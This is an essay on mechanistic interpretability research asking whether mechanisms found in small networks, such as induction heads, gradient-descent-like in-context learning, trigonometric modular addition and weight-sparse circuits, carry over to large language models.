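They next disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind by fixing their outputs at an average value, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling FV heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads still reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads, which seemed to support the earlier view.

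However, the two scores are correlated. FV heads typically have higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, although few heads are in the top 2 per cent on both scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled induction heads again, this time leaving the top 2 per cent of FV heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, this had about the same effect as disabling random heads. Disabling FV heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy considerably.

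A comparison with random heads did not reveal this problem. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a similar comparison, between disabling the 2 per cent of heads in each layer that copy most strongly and disabling an equal number of random heads. This controls for the amount of damage but doesn't separate two mechanisms that share some of the same heads.

The two studies also measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt used the 2022 measure, which compares the 500th token with the 50th, disabling induction heads harmed performance more than disabling FV heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. This is plausible because long texts repeat names and phrases, which a model can predict by copying. Both results can therefore be right, but the 2022 measure is a poor guide to how models learn a new task from a few examples.

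Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while FV heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many heads that became FV heads had high induction scores at first, and no head changed from an FV head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads help FV heads to form, but other FV heads never had high induction scores. A better test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether FV heads still develop.

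The small induction models described earlier could not have revealed FV heads, because their tasks always put the answer in the prompt. The law for how long their circuit takes to form is also hard to test on ordinary text, because it depends on the number of item–label pairs in each prompt. To test it, researchers would have to train larger models on prompts where they control that number.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

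*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, shows that one layer of linear attention can make the same prediction as a single step of gradient descent. It also gives strong evidence that attention-only transformers learn this construction when trained on simple regression tasks. Deeper transformers learn an accelerated version of gradient descent.

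Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that even if some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a particular task, ordinary language training may not produce them. In the regression studies, every training prompt is a list of examples followed by a query, so learning from the examples is the only way to do well. Language models train on natural text, most of which does not have this form.

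Shen and colleagues first tested whether the order of the examples matters. Order makes no difference in ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all the examples before each step, or in the linear-attention formula, which sums over them. But when LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, received the same eight news items in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed. They varied more than they did after fine-tuning with two variants of gradient descent that can depend on order.

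This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but not an approximate one. Suppose a prompt has two examples with the same input, 1, and different answers, 2 and 4. For a query of 1 and a step size of 1, the linear-attention formula gives 3 in either order. If the later example counted twice as much as the earlier one, the output would be 3.33 when the 4 came last and 2.67 when the 2 came last. That would still be a gradient step, but on a loss that gives the later example more weight.

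Shen and colleagues also point out that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the construction's query and key matrices would have to be zero. The real matrices contain far fewer values near zero. This is weaker evidence, because we could rotate all the token vectors in the construction and adjust its weights to match. The layer would then compute the same thing, but its weights would no longer be mostly zero.

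Their most direct test compared prompting with actual gradient descent. They either gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in its prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples and then asked the question without them in the prompt. In the theory, gradient descent acts on a smaller model hidden inside the transformer, so in some runs they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer.

Prompting was usually more accurate than fine-tuning, and the two methods differed in which ten tokens they ranked most likely to come next. On a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, fine-tuning was 49 per cent accurate with eight examples and 75 per cent with 512. Shen and colleagues suggest that the examples in a prompt may help the model recognise a task it has already learned. The linear-attention layer, by contrast, starts every prompt with a weight of zero and can learn the task only from the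 examples.

The disagreement about likely tokens is weaker evidence against the equivalence than it seems, because models fine-tuned by gradient descent with different learning rates and for different lengths of time also tended to disagree with one another. Shen and colleagues could not test every possible hidden model, and they conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. Language models do learn from examples in their prompts, but these tests give no evidence that they do so by gradient descent.

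The numerical law has not had a fair test, because the formula for the linear-attention layer's smallest possible error depends on the number of input dimensions, and it isn't clear what that number would be for a text such as a news item.

### How a small transformer adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (addition modulo 113). The network learned from 30 per cent of all possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

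It did this with trigonometry. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at an angle of 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and combines them with the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 8 and 6, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

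A single circle with 113 positions would be unreliable because one wrong answer would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number n is at an angle of kn × 360°/113. Nanda and colleagues found five important frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

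The interventions support this explanation well. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's outputs greatly increased its loss. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

The network also showed grokking. It memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data, then gradually formed the trigonometric circuit by about pass 9,400. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could track the circuit's formation only because they knew which frequencies to look for, and they caution that their measures are specific to small networks on this task.

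Other networks learn related solutions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes recurrent networks that learned modular addition using a few frequencies and low-rank weights, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a theory of how such features emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

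### Addition in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports circular representations of numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, although circles are less obviously useful for ordinary addition, which does not wrap around. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was correct 81 per cent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98 per cent.

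The models represent each number by its position along a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix. For 37, the position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, 7, and the position on the circle of period 2 shows that the number is odd. Adding 25 moves the position on the circle of period 10 from 7 to 2, the last digit of 62.

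To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on the wrong sum and then inserted a representation of the right number. Inserting the model's own hidden state raised the output score of the right answer by 8.34. A helix with only nine components raised it by 7.21, and the nine directions with the most variance raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses circles to represent numbers when it adds.

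There is weaker evidence that the large model adds numbers in the same way as the small network. Kantamneni and Tegmark found attention heads that carry the two numbers to the last position, feed-forward layers that form the helix for the sum, and later layers that turn this helix into an answer, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities but have not shown that it does.

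*Close enough?* (2026) recounts a different description of the process from Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. The two descriptions may partly cover the same computation, since a circle of period 10 tracks the units digit.

Months are a better test of the small network's algorithm because they wrap around and language models represent them on a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle.

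They showed this by copying part of the hidden state from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then usually gave the ordinary sum, such as 14 for six months after August (or sometimes, for unclear reasons, 114). It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. A circle of period 12 would put 9 and 21 in the same place, so the model can't have been relying on such a circle at that stage.

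The same method helped to explain some of Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying the hidden state into an addition prompt can produce the correct sum, 30. The correct sum appeared in 63 per cent of the tests on months questions that the model answered wrongly. The model could often add the numbers but then failed to convert the total to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. The neurons form groups, and each group handles a circle with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours by changing the positions on these circles, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. This suggests that the circles aren't the only thing affecting the answer.

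The small network was therefore a good guide to the components of the language model's algorithm, but not to the whole algorithm. It gave researchers a reason to look for sines and cosines, and in both networks many neurons specialise in one frequency. But it gave no sign that a language model would reuse ordinary addition for a task that wraps around, because a network trained only on modular addition has no other skill to reuse.

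Circular patterns alone are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds them in the number representations of all kinds of language model, but only some combinations of data, architecture, training method and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) produce representations in which a linear rule can separate numbers by remainder. If the tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits, ordinary addition involves a modular problem. For example, the last token of the answer to 700 + 600 = 1,300 is 300, which is the sum modulo 1,000. In models that learned addition from scratch, the tokeniser determined whether circular patterns appeared.

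*Close enough?* describes work by Štefánik and colleagues, who could predict how accurately language models do arithmetic from how closely the models' number representations follow sine waves. This is a quantitative result about large models, but the researchers did not derive it from a small one.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

Another way to reduce the gap is to make the language model easier to analyse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

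They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when everything else was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not compensate for its loss.

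In a model of a given size, having fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights, and so fewer per neuron, had smaller circuits and made better predictions. But Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. They also say these models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

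A circuit that detects nested lists shows how a finding from a sparse model can carry over to a dense one. The circuit averages a signal that marks opening brackets. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the circuit classifies a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. A ten-token nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, so the circuit classifies it correctly. If the list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average drops to 0.05 and the circuit incorrectly classifies it as flat.

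Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the full sparse model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on longer lists. Since the researchers made the same change to the input in both cases, this supports the claim that an intervention has the same effect in sparse and dense models. It doesn't show that dense models also average brackets, because they could fail on long lists for some other reason.

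Gao and colleagues also tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back before each attention or feed-forward layer. They trained the sparse model to keep predictions close to those of the dense model alone when part of the computation ran in each model. A researcher could then study the sparse model as a stand-in for the dense one.

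The researchers describe these results as preliminary and say only that they suggest the method could help explain existing models. The simplified transformers failed on new bracket patterns, and a bridged model could similarly match the dense model on familiar code but differ from it elsewhere. Researchers would therefore need to test both models on inputs unlike those in training.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are easier to explain individually than the weights in dense models. So far, sparse training has produced language models that are easier to understand, but it has done little to explain the models people already use.

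### The dispute over solvable models

Simon and colleagues argue that solvable models can help researchers build intuition about how larger networks learn and decide what to look for in them. They hope to see their theory work alongside interpretability research, with the theory resembling physics and interpretability resembling biology. But they expect the theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in order to have a simple account of realistic networks.

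This position is consistent if small models supply hypotheses and large models test them. But success in a small network only weakly supports the theory, because the theory may not apply to networks that small. Simon and colleagues also want precise predictions, mostly about average properties of training and performance. The three cases above give little support of that kind, because none of the studies took a formula from a small model and confirmed it in a language model.

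One objection to relying on small models, which Yin and Steinhardt stress, is that findings may not hold at larger scale. In their study of induction heads, the two kinds of attention head they compared had similar effects in a 70-million-parameter model but very different effects in models with more than a billion parameters. However, circular representations of numbers appear both in a one-layer transformer and in Llama-3.1-8B, so larger models sometimes use the same kind of representation as small ones.

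Shen and colleagues object mainly to the training data. They accept that researchers will use simpler settings, but want those settings to be similar enough to real language models for the conclusions to apply to them. The months result supports this view, because Llama-3.1-8B used ordinary addition, which it had learned from natural text, where a specialised network would have learned modular addition.

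Mechanisms in large models also overlap, a problem that researchers cannot detect by studying a small model with only one mechanism. Researchers who disabled induction heads also disabled heads that partly worked as function vector (FV) heads, and they attributed the combined effect to induction. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise warn that the trigonometric method may be one of several that a language model uses for addition.

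Even so, the small models led to useful experiments in all three cases. Shen and colleagues tested the gradient descent theory's prediction about the order of examples, and the failure of that prediction ruled out the simplest version of the theory. Work on small models led Feucht and colleagues to look for circles, which helped them show that the model was using the wrong period for modular addition. The induction circuit gave Olsson and colleagues a precise pattern to search for in much larger models.

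Researchers risk treating a well-understood mechanism as the default explanation. Induction heads looked important when compared with random heads, but their role in learning from a few examples became clear only when Yin and Steinhardt compared them with a specific rival mechanism. Researchers who apply a mechanism from a small model to a large one should therefore test it against at least one plausible alternative.

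Researchers could also put the missing feature back into the small model. To follow up the months result, they could train a small transformer on both ordinary and modular addition and see whether it reuses one for the other. For induction heads, they could use prompts whose answers do not appear among the examples. If the small model then behaved like the large one, the feature's absence would be a good candidate for the cause of the mismatch, and researchers might still be able to analyse the network.
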